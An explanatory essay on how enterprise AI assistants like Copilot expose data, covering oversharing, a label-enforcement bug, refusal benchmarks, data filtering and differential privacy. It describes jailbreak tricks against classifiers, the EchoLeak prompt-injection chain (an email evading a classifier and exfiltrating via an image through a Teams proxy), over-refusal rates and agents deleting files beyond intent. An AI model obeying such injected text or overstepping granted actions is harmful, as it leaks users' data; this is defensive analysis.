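Companies that use Microsoft's office software keep many of their shared files in SharePoint, a system of internal sites that each have their own members and permissions. In *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, Minasyan (2025) attributes most internal oversharing to configuration rather than malice. For example, someone makes a new site readable by the whole company, or leaves the default sharing option on "everyone". A folder's permissions can also come to differ from its site's, so an owner who later tightens the site may leave the folder open.

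Group membership causes a slower kind of drift. Suppose the employee shares the contract draft with a purchasing group of 40 people. Two years later the group has 90 members, because new people keep joining and nobody leaves after changing jobs. Another 50 people can now open the draft, although nobody has changed its permissions.

Microsoft's *Governance in the age of AI*, a guide to how the company manages its own files, explains that employees often shared a file with a large group because they didn't know which group contained everyone who needed it and found adding each person by name too cumbersome.

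The guide's remedy is to share files through a link that works for anyone in the company who receives it. A file shared this way appears in search results and Copilot answers only for people who were sent the link, whereas a file shared with a group can appear for every member. The protection weakens if someone pastes the link into a widely read document, so Microsoft disables these links for its most sensitive files and no longer makes them the default for others.

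### When a search covers everything

Wide permissions used to do less damage because people rarely found the sensitive files they could open. Suppose an employee can open 500,000 files, of which 50 are sensitive and open by mistake. If the employee opens 200 files at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the 50 is about 2%. An AI assistant searches all 500,000 files for every question, so a sensitive file will probably turn up whenever it matches the question well.

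Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, told Fortune that the designers of corporate permission systems assumed enough friction would deter curious people, but that agents "don't get frustrated or tired" (John, 2026, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). Microsoft also writes in its guide that "security through obscurity" no longer works.

Before companies had AI assistants, employees could already type "redundancies" into a company search engine, but they had to suspect there was something to find. An assistant can show confidential information to someone who wasn't looking for it. In the TikTok sketch that John describes, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals for the next quarter. Copilot finds a restructuring plan marked "Don't Share" and suggests goals that take into account that her job ends in February. Microsoft has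 used a similar example at its own conference, in which a question about the company's structure brings up a confidential reorganisation.

The sketch is a joke, but Bargury says, without giving a number, that Zenity has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access to it.

### How much companies overshare

Bastion's *Microsoft Copilot Is Reading Your Confidential Emails* reports that Concentric AI analysed more than 550 million records and found that companies overshared 16% of their business-critical data, an average of 802,000 files per organisation. Concentric AI is the data-security company whose chief scientist argues for access limits.

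If both figures describe the same files, the average organisation had about five million business-critical ones, so the organisations sampled were probably large. The result also depends on how Concentric AI defines "business-critical" and "overshared". A handbook open to too many people might count the same as a payroll file. Concentric AI sells products that find overshared data, so it has a reason to define both terms broadly. The figure is therefore better evidence that large companies have too many open files to check by hand than that 16% of any company's secrets are exposed.

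Surveys of administrators measure whether the people in charge know who has access. In CoreView's *2026 State of AI in Microsoft 365*, 49% of 500 IT leaders said they could not clearly see what had changed, who had access, or why. CoreView sells software for managing Microsoft 365, so it benefits from a high number. Still, an administrator who doesn't know who has access can't confirm that the permissions are correct.

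### Companies that delayed Copilot

CoreView published a more widely reported survey on 21 July 2026. *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot* found that 66% of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over concerns that it could expose confidential SharePoint data. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that three-quarters of top executives had ordered a delay, compared with 60% of managers. Simon Azzopardi, CoreView's chief executive, thinks senior leaders are pausing because they can see "a decade of sharing links and permissions nobody cleaned up". A simpler explanation is that executives have more authority to stop a project.

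According to SecurityBrief, the respondents were IT, security and infrastructure decision-makers, mostly in North America. CoreView's *2026 State of Microsoft 365 Security Report* draws on 279 IT and security leaders. If that is the same survey, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. The headline figure also combines cancellations with delays, so it doesn't show how many companies abandoned the product.

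Another figure from the survey, 73%, has been reported in two ways. CoreView says 73% of enterprises are concerned that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally. Palmer says 73% of delaying organisations gave such exposure as their reason. Both versions measure concern about exposure, not how often it happens.

Of the organisations that delayed Copilot, 48% were highly concerned about anonymous SharePoint links, compared with 14% of those that had deployed it. The companies that went ahead may have fixed their links first, or they may have been less worried to begin with.

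Many companies already use AI assistants and agents. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 15 million, and Microsoft estimates that 80% of Fortune 500 companies use active AI agents (*80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents*, 2026). Neither figure shows whether these companies corrected their permissions before adopting them.

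The CoreView survey poses a problem for people who want to protect data by limiting access. Two-thirds of these companies held back, so many of the people who manage permissions evidently don't trust those permissions. A company that can't correct them may also decide to go without the assistant altogether.

### Labels as a second barrier

A company that doubts its file permissions are strict enough can add a separate rule about what the assistant may process. An employee or a program attaches a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file or email. An administrator then writes a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that excludes anything with that label from Copilot. Employees with permission can still open the file, but Copilot should not use it.

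The rule works only if the label is right. Microsoft uses four labels on its own files and advises other companies to have no more than five main ones, because employees have to understand them. New files take the label of the site where they are stored, and Microsoft deletes sites that have no label. Software also checks for labelling mistakes. If an employee labels a file containing a password "General", the software can apply a stricter label or block everyone but the owner from opening the file.

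Microsoft acknowledges that automated checks miss things a person would notice, such as the code name of an unreleased product. It also exempts some finance staff from the checks because their work requires them to put passwords or card numbers in documents.

The assistant may still have access to a correctly labelled file in some applications. *Outlook Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential E-mails* quotes Microsoft documentation stating that content excluded from Copilot in certain Office applications remains available to it "for other scenarios". A company therefore has to check which applications its exclusion rule covers.

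### The Copilot label failure

In January 2026, a DLP rule of this kind failed even though the labels were correct. Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, though other folders appeared unaffected. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft attributed it to a code error in an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

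These dates mean the failure lasted about three weeks or more. Office365ITPros says the flaw was active for a while before Microsoft accepted that it was real, and asks whether it had always existed or came with a later change. Knutsson adds in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security* that Microsoft did not disclose how many organisations were affected, but classed the problem as an advisory, which usually indicates limited scope.

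Microsoft replied that the error "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". In the full statement, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, the company says its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact", but accepts that Copilot should have excluded the emails.

OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, describes "privacy breaches". Microsoft's reply addresses that kind of complaint. By the company's account, users got summaries only of emails they had written themselves, so no colleague or stranger read their mail.

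A company that excludes confidential email from its assistant may want to keep the text out of a model's context, where an injected instruction could use it. The rule failed to do that. The company isn't trying to hide the email from the person who wrote it, so that person's right to read it is irrelevant here. Saying that data protection policies remained intact is therefore misleading, unless it means only that the settings were unchanged.

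The failure shows that enforcement outside the model depends on the code being correct. It required neither an attacker nor a misjudgement by the model. A software rule can also fail for many customers at once, and in the affected folders the failure seems to have been systematic rather than occasional. Anyone who calculated the risk of a leak by assuming that the rule never failed would have underestimated it for weeks.

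The fault does not show that rules in software are as unreliable as a model's judgement, because it had a specific cause that Microsoft could correct for every customer with one update. A test could also have found it easily. Office365ITPros notes that confidential messages naturally end up in Sent Items, so that folder was an obvious place to check. When the site tested the repaired rule with a confidential email about an invented Project Bunny, Copilot said it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. This reply protected the text but confirmed that a confidential message about the project existed.

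The ordinary file permissions apparently held throughout, which is a reason to use more than one barrier. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* also argues that the controls should run on a separate system from the AI platform, so that a bug in the platform cannot switch them off. It credits the argument to Kiteworks, which sells such a system. Separation would help with this kind of bug as long as all of the assistant's requests went through the other system, but the company would have another set of rules to maintain and more code that could have bugs.

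### Bargury's objection

Bargury thinks companies put too much hope in restricting access. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports that he told Fortune that keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach is "like playing a game of Whac-a-Mole". Agents act for users, run on users' computers and find data that nobody explicitly gave them. He advises companies to assume that agents will find sensitive data, and to focus on detecting when they do and reacting fast. He has a commercial interest in this advice, because his company, Zenity, sells monitoring for agents. It raised $125 million in August 2026.

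An agent can get around restrictions that apply to only one product. For example, hiding a site from Copilot does not hide it from an agent that a programmer runs on a laptop. In IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential*, Dominik Angerer, chief executive of the software company Storyblok, says that most people he knows log an agent in as themselves, which gives it all their access rights.

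Microsoft offers several measures, some of which deal with this problem better than others. The last column of the table assumes that the other agent can open files directly using the employee's login.

| Measure | What it does | Does it also limit another agent with the employee's login? |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Limits Copilot's search to selected sites | No |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Hides a site from Copilot and from company-wide search | No, if the employee can still open the site |
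| DLP rule based on labels | Stops Copilot from processing labelled files | No |
| Restricted Access Control | Lets only listed people open a site, whatever its other permissions | Yes, unless the employee is on the list |
| Corrected permissions | Remove access that people don't need | Yes |

The last two measures limit the employee, so they also limit any agent that has only the employee's rights. They are less like Whac-a-Mole than Bargury suggests. Removing a large group from a site can cut off that group's access to thousands of files at once, and a list of permitted people protects a site even if its other permissions contain mistakes. A company could start with the sites that hold payroll, board papers and legal advice, where a leak would do the most damage.

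If Brenda has already read the restructuring plan, an alert comes too late to keep it from her. An alert is more useful when an agent has started to collect files but has not yet shown or sent them to anyone. It can also reveal a bad permission before the next person finds it. But the monitoring software must be able to identify the plan as sensitive, so missing labels can weaken detection as well as prevention.

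### What a clean-up takes

Checking every file is impractical. At ten seconds per file, one person would need about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work, to check Concentric AI's average of 802,000 files. Microsoft's guide for administrators therefore advises companies to find the riskiest sites, restrict them temporarily and then correct their permissions.

*Episode 1* (Stout, 2025) gives a timetable from Microsoft for companies on one of its standard licences. The first stage is optional and takes two to four days. Administrators give a small group of employees access to Copilot and can restrict its search to a chosen set of up to 100 popular, low-risk sites. The second stage takes two to four weeks. Administrators look for overshared sites, ask the owners to review access and turn on the DLP rules. Then they remove the restriction on Copilot's search. After that the work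 continues indefinitely.

This is a plan rather than a measured result, and it comes from a company that wants customers to deploy Copilot. A few weeks may be enough to protect the most dangerous sites, but probably not to correct permissions that have built up over a decade in a large company. The temporary restrictions are more persuasive because they let a company start with a small set of checked sites, although the assistant then can't answer questions about anything outside them.

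Minasyan says that Copilot customers get SharePoint Advanced Management, which produces permission reports and can lock down a site, at no extra cost. Other features require a more expensive licence. But employees still have to do much of the work, because an administrator can see that 3,000 people have access to a folder without knowing which of them need it.

Automatic reviews also have to cover the right sites. Microsoft's default risk assessment runs every week on a company's 100 most active sites, where a mistake would affect the most people in ordinary use. But an assistant can find an old spreadsheet on a site that nobody has visited for years, so companies need a separate process for inactive sites. Microsoft's tools can archive these sites or ask their owners to confirm that the sites are still needed.

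Keeping access settings correct takes continuing effort. For each of Microsoft's own shared workspaces, a full-time employee has to confirm every six months that the label, members and sharing settings are right. Microsoft may delete workspaces that nobody confirms, though it keeps archived copies for a time. If mistakes arise evenly over the six months and every review catches them all, an incorrect permission lasts three months on average. The average is longer if reviews miss some mistakes.

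Microsoft also searches for sites that share its most sensitive class of data with more than 5,000 users, and requires some of their owners to correct them. It says that oversharing is "in some ways" inevitable because people make mistakes. Microsoft designed the software, has a large IT department and was the first large company to deploy Copilot, but it still needs to look for such sites. A smaller company is unlikely to eliminate oversharing.

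The guide says Microsoft tracks its improvement over time but does not publish the results, so it is hard to say how much exposure the work removes. Fewer people can open a file once its permissions are corrected. How much this reduces leaks depends on whether reviewers find the files that matter, which a count of corrected permissions would not measure.

Imperfect permissions are still useful. If a clean-up restricts access to nine in ten overshared files, a hijacked assistant can reach far fewer of them. However, the company can rule out a leak only for files that someone has checked.

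### Tools the company did not choose

Correct permissions on the company's assistant do not stop an employee from using another one. Suppose an employee who is entitled to open the contract draft copies it into a chatbot on a personal account and asks for a summary. The company's assistant is not involved, so none of its access checks, labels or filters apply, and the text is now on a system the company does not control.

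Security staff call the use of unapproved AI products "shadow AI". According to a Netskope report cited by ITPro, almost a third of workers were using AI covertly at work. Netskope sells software that monitors what employees send to cloud services, so it has an interest in the result.

In a Microsoft survey reported by TechDefused, generative AI was involved in 32% of data security incidents. The figure doesn't separate approved tools from unapproved ones, so it can't show how many of those incidents came from employees pasting data into their own accounts. In the same survey, 47% of respondents had adopted AI-specific controls, up eight percentage points from the year before.

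Companies can use data loss prevention (DLP) software on employees' computers and web traffic to warn employees who try to upload sensitive data, or to block the upload. The software controls where data goes, but doesn't limit what the company's own assistant may read. Like other content filters, it detects a card number more easily than a paragraph from a contract, and an employee can bypass it by retyping either on a phone.

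File permissions still help, because an employee who cannot open the board paper cannot paste it anywhere. The contract draft is harder to protect because the employee needs it for work. Giving employees a good approved assistant may reduce the temptation to use another, which is a reason not to make its limits too strict. Microsoft similarly warns that employees who cannot create their own shared workspaces may turn to methods the IT department does not support. A company that delays Copilot because of its open folders may therefore end up with more of its data in personal chatbot accounts. The CoreView survey did not report what employees used instead at companies that delayed Copilot.

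## Harms that limits on data access do not prevent

Even if the company corrects every permission and its employees use only the approved assistant, one of them could ask it how to make a toxin. The company's files contain nothing about toxins, but the model may have learned the answer in training, and an access check only controls which files enter the context. People who prioritize protecting the model have this kind of harm in mind.

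### Dangerous knowledge in the model

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but honest scientists ask similar questions. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 protein-design requests, in groups of three that involved the same work on a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous target. In one group, for example, the task was to design a molecule that binds to a human protein, a tuberculosis protein or a bacterial toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

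A high refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean good protection. Weidener and colleagues therefore also used a measure called Youden's *J*:

*J* = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the dangerous requests. These scores depend on a debatable label, because a molecule that binds to a toxin might be an antidote. Weidener and colleagues have a reason to want fewer refusals, because they work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had run into such refusals themselves.

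*BioFirewall* (2026) reports a more recent test, in which models had to screen biological sequences for hazards. These are the shares that each model declined to examine:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 45.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% | 69.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

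Opus 4.8 distinguished toxins from harmless sequences much better than Sonnet 5 did. Haiku 4.5 examined every sequence and flagged none of the toxins. But even a low rate of wrongful refusals matters when most requests are harmless. If 10 of 1,000 sequences were toxins, Opus 4.8 would refuse about 8 of them and about 65 harmless ones, so about nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes.

Developers can add classifiers that block a dangerous answer even if the model would otherwise give it. Anthropic's earlier system checked questions and answers separately. Attackers got around it by scattering a question through computer code, or by telling the model to call chemicals "food flavorings". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that reads each answer together with its question. A probe that uses little compute checks every exchange and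 sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier.

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over about 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons. No attack got all eight. The earlier system had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find about four, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the improvement is plausible but not certain.

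The new system flagged only 0.05% of requests in a month of real traffic, but most of that traffic presumably had nothing to do with weapons or biology. If 1% of requests concerned relevant science and all the flagged requests were among them, the system would be stopping 5% of those science requests. Cunningham and colleagues do not give a rate for harmless science questions, which a biologist would want to know.

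OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its safeguards will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, but doesn't say how often.

OpenAI also restricts Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar restriction for biology. It divides 542 test questions into 249 that a model should refuse for almost everyone, 149 that it could answer for verified scientists, and 144 that it should always answer. This applies least privilege to knowledge instead of files. A file has a fixed list of permitted readers, but a model or classifier has to decide which group each new question belongs to.

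### Personal data memorised in training

Models also learn facts about people. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) reports that the web text used for training contains millions of pieces of personal information. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) found many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a public dataset widely used for training.

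*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to get personal details out of a model. Someone can supply the words that came just before the detail in the training data, give the person's name, or ask for "some phone numbers", which requires no knowledge of the victim.

An attacker may be able to get personal data out of a model without asking for it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes giving an older open model, GPT-J-6B, a blank email header 5,000 times. Its replies contained an average of 374 different real addresses from the Enron emails in its training data. Refusal training is poorly suited to stopping this attack because a blank header contains no request to refuse.

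A filter that removed anything resembling an email address from the output would block harmless addresses the model had invented along with real ones, and the office assistant could not give an employee the supplier's address. A filter that blocked only memorised addresses would need a list of them, which would itself be sensitive.

### Harm done in conversation

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have hardly eaten for a week, feel worthless and want a stricter diet. If the chatbot supplies one, it may do serious harm. Limits on data access would not prevent this, because the chatbot uses only what the user typed and leaks nothing. Deleting the sensitive details from the message would make matters worse by leaving what looks like an ordinary question about dieting.

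A model can also manipulate users with information they have given it. For example, if a customer tells a shop's chatbot that they are anxious, it might exaggerate a danger to sell them insurance. Limits on data help a little if the chatbot remembers earlier conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined a set of memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users and found psychological information in 52% of them. Deleting these memories would make it harder for a chatbot to exploit what a customer said in the past, but it could still exploit what they say in the current conversation.

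This leaves the model's judgement as the main protection, perhaps with a classifier that reads the whole conversation. OpenAI says Astra is safer than Sol when the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and that it applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. It also says Astra refuses fewer harmless requests. OpenAI gives no figures for these claims in its safety overview, so they are better evidence of what the company is trying to improve than of how well it has succeeded.

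### False content in a permitted source

An application can cause a bad decision without leaking any data. Suppose the purchasing handbook says that contracts above £50,000 need a second signature, and someone changes the figure to £500,000. An employee asks whether an £80,000 contract needs one. The assistant reads the handbook, as it should, and answers that it doesn't.

The change to the company's own handbook contains no injected instruction for a detector to find. Labels that track trust don't help either if the software treats the handbook as trusted. Restricting who can edit the handbook would help, but that controls which people can change the data rather than what the assistant can read.

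A capable model might notice that the figure conflicts with an older policy or with how the company handled its last contract, but Fei and colleagues found that leading models rarely flagged a false account number. The model also needs to see the other documents to notice a conflict, so access limits can remove the evidence it needs to catch the error.

For example, suppose any one source has a 5% chance of being wrong. If the assistant checks three independent sources and goes with the majority, the chance that at least two are wrong is

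3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

When a document may contain a wrong figure, restricting the assistant to that document is often worse than letting it read several and compare them. Comparing three sources doesn't help if two of them copied their figure from the third, and reading more widely gives an attacker more places to plant malicious content.

### Facts inferred from permitted records

Access checks apply to each record, but someone can combine permitted records to work out a forbidden one. Suppose a manager may see each team's total salary but not what any individual earns. A team of 12 has a total of £612,000 in March. One person joins in April, nobody else's pay changes, and the total rises to £671,000. The manager can then work out that the new person earns £59,000.

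£671,000 − £612,000 = £59,000

Suppose a manager is allowed to see a team's total salary but not individual salaries. If the manager sees the total before and after one person joins, and no other salary changes, the difference is the new person's salary. The manager can learn it even though every access check works correctly. A rule against showing totals for fewer than ten people would not help if the team already had ten or more members. A model might refuse to do the subtraction, but the manager can do it without the model.

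Models can also make less obvious inferences, and no access rule can list every combination of harmless facts that reveals a sensitive one. *Position* (2025) argues that privacy research focuses too much on memorised text, and lists inferring details such as age and location from available data as a separate threat. *Hubble* (2025) reports that even small models trained on chat histories can indirectly reveal what the people in those chats are like.

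For totals, adding random noise is a better defence. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one record. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ by one record. A program *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> × P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. When ε is small, any result is almost as likely without a person's record as with it, so the result says little about that person. The term δ is a very small allowance for exceptions.

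To protect the individual salaries in a total, software can cap each salary in the calculation and add noise with an average size of the cap divided by ε. With a cap of £150,000 and ε = 1, the average size of the noise is £150,000. This noise hides the £59,000 salary but makes the total for a team of 13 almost useless. For a company of 10,000 people with a £510 million payroll, the same noise is about 0.03% of the total.

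The manager could try to average out the noise by repeating the question. Each new answer weakens the guarantee. For example, ten answers with ε = 1 have a combined ε of up to 10. The software therefore has to keep count and eventually stop answering, or give the same noisy answer each time.

### Destructive actions within granted rights

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to clear old versions of the contract out of a shared folder. The assistant has permission to delete files there, and it deletes the signed copy because of its earlier date. Limits on what the assistant can read would not have prevented this, and might have made it more likely, since an assistant that can't open a file can't check whether it is signed.

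Better models make fewer such mistakes. OpenAI says Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions. But even with the confirmation policy on, Astra caused unintended outcomes in 3.0% of the company's deliberately awkward workplace tests. At that rate, an assistant that encountered 23 equally awkward cases would have about an even chance of causing at least one unintended outcome.

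Limits on actions are more dependable here. The company can deny the assistant permission to delete files, or have software move "deleted" files to a bin for 30 days. Rules on tool calls can require a person's approval before the assistant deletes more than a few files at once.

Backups limit the damage from mistakes that get through. If the company backs up its files every night, it should lose at most a day's work, as long as somebody notices the mistake while the right backup still exists. If it keeps backups for 30 days, a file that the assistant deleted 45 days ago may be gone for good. The assistant's account must also be unable to change or delete the backups. Backups can't undo a payment or an email that the assistant has already sent.

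### Removing dangerous material before training

People who prioritize protecting the data propose to address dangerous knowledge by removing the material before the model learns it. This extends the argument for access limits from the documents a model reads in use to its training data.

The reply is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a research review, describes evidence that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses a capability without removing it. Further training can bring the capability back.

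In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the alternative, which is to filter the training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and made a list of terms associated with dangerous biology. Documents containing fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. In one version of the filter, a classifier reviewed some of the rest. The strictest version removed every document with two or more of the terms. Even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

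The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and performed about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models with safeguards added after training. One of those later safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text, but it quickly lost its effect when the team trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

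These results are strong evidence that filtering is harder to undo than refusal training, but they don't show that its effects are permanent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, and think that good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power. They also tested relatively small models with multiple-choice questions about related but less dangerous facts, which is very different from testing whether someone could build a weapon.

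Removing whole documents also wastes useful text. Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the largest model was still far smaller than commercial ones.

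Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This is evidence against the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. A developer may therefore be able to use both token filtering and refusal training on the same model.

Filtering training data requires someone to decide what to remove, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls obtaining good labels at scale a critical challenge. It discusses an alternative that steers dangerous knowledge into particular parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters afterwards.

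Filtering probably works best for specialised facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues found that it doesn't reliably prevent toxic language or willingness to help with harmful requests, so it is unlikely to stop a chatbot from manipulating a customer. Cyberattacks may also be difficult to prevent by filtering. According to OpenAI, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws. No training document described those flaws, so a developer would have to remove much of the model's general skill with software to prevent it from finding them.

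### When filtered knowledge returns in the context

A model can also use dangerous information that was not in its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with the relevant abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well. An office assistant with web search could likewise find and explain such a paper, although its user could also have found it with an ordinary search.

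Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it complemented the filter. But all of the defences failed when the team retrained a model on dangerous text and then gave it the abstracts. A filtered open-weight model is therefore only a partial barrier against someone who has the right documents and can retrain it.

For a model that runs on the developer's own servers, supplying the removed knowledge through the context can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the removed material in a separate database that the model can search only for trusted users. Ordinary access checks would then work, because the knowledge is again in files with a list of permitted readers. This still depends on the filter having removed the knowledge from the model, and on the model having no other way to find it.

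### Training with differential privacy

Filtering works less well for personal data, because a home address can appear in almost any document. Differential privacy lets a developer keep the document but limit what the model learns from it. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps, each based on a batch of examples. Differentially private training caps each example's influence on a step and adds random noise.

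Google trained its one-billion-parameter model VaultGemma using differential privacy with ε at most 2. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that when Google gave the model the beginnings of about a million passages from its training data, it reproduced none of the continuations. All the Gemma models trained without differential privacy had memorised some text.

The differential privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person. If someone's address appears in seven sequences, the combined ε can rise from 2 to as high as 14, which raises the factor *e*<sup>ε</sup> from about 7 to about 1.2 million. A detail that appears in only one sequence is therefore well protected, but one that appears in many, such as a celebrity's birthday, may have almost no formal protection.

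The protection also makes the model less accurate. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and used software to check each claim. The table combines their results for science articles with Google's results for trivia questions.

| Model | Differential privacy | Trivia questions answered correctly | Correct claims in science articles |
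|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | Yes | 11.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | No | 39.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters, released in 2019 | No | 6.0% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma did no better on the science articles than GPT-2 XL, which was about six years older and was probably not trained on them. VaultGemma's gap with Gemma 3 may come partly from Gemma 3's newer design. But Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma without differential privacy, scored 50.3%, although it has twice as many parameters. Differential privacy therefore probably accounts for much of the loss.

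Ramesh and colleagues also trained the small model GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none of them, not even the most frequent, which it saw 900 times each. VaultGemma did learn some recent facts with a much lower ε, so the result depends on the scale of training. But a company that trains a model on its own contracts will usually have only a few copies of each, and differential privacy works by preventing the model from learning such rare details. If employees need the assistant to know what a contract says, the company would do better to keep the contract in a file and check who may open it.

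## What incidents in deployed systems show

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests, in which researchers choose both the attacks and the data. Incidents in working systems also show which protections a company had turned on and what it changed when they failed. The table compares four incidents using the same five questions.

| | EchoLeak, 2025 | SearchLeak, 2026 | Copilot label failure, 2026 | Medicare portal, 2026 |
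|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did it begin? | A stranger's email | A link with a prompt in it | A coding error | A research question |
| Which model-level protection was present? | A classifier for planted instructions | Guardrails that the finder doesn't specify | None that mattered, because nobody manipulated the model | The model's training, without the full safeguards of public products |
| What data was in reach? | Mail and files the employee could open | Mail, calendar and files the employee could open | Confidential emails the employee had written | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics |
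| How did data leave? | In the address of an image | In the address of an image | It didn't, because the employee got the summary | In the server's replies to the agent |
| What did the fix change? | Copilot strips some links and images from outside content, and reportedly has options to leave out outside messages in certain contexts | Microsoft patched its servers | Microsoft corrected the code | A minister asked for the data to move to a newer platform |

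Security researchers staged EchoLeak and SearchLeak to demonstrate flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Nobody intended the other two.

### EchoLeak

The security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot, and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from the company's report. An outside attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a work question, Copilot's search retrieves the email, and the instructions enter its context. Copilot then puts sensitive text from its context into its reply, in a form that makes the employee's browser send the text to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

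One of Microsoft's three safeguards against this was a classifier that scanned incoming text for planted instructions. The researchers got past it by wording the email as a request to a human colleague. The email also included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so the employee could not trace the odd reply back to it.

Software also removed links to outside sites from Copilot's replies, because a web address can contain data. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a less common one. A link sends data only when someone clicks it, so the researchers used an image, which a browser loads automatically.

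The last safeguard was a list of sites from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on it, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch any address it received. The browser requested the image through the Teams service, which sent the request, including the stolen text, to the attacker's server.

Only the classifier was a model-level protection. The link filter and the list of approved sites were fixed rules, which people who put the data first prefer, and they failed as well. The argument for combining several checks is based on each one missing some share of attacks. But an attacker who finds a gap in a fixed rule can use it every time until somebody closes it, and can look for the gaps one by one.

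Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025 and published an advisory in June. The advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), describes an "AI command injection" that could "disclose information over a network". Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the unusual links and embedded images from outside content. That removes a ready-made link from an email, but an attacker could still describe the link in words and have the model write it. The patches also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, although Copilot may then miss something relevant.

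Reddy and Gujral also recommend putting markers around outside text and telling the model not to obey anything between them. They think this kind of hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak. But markers don't provide a hard separation, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues nearly always got past them.

### SearchLeak

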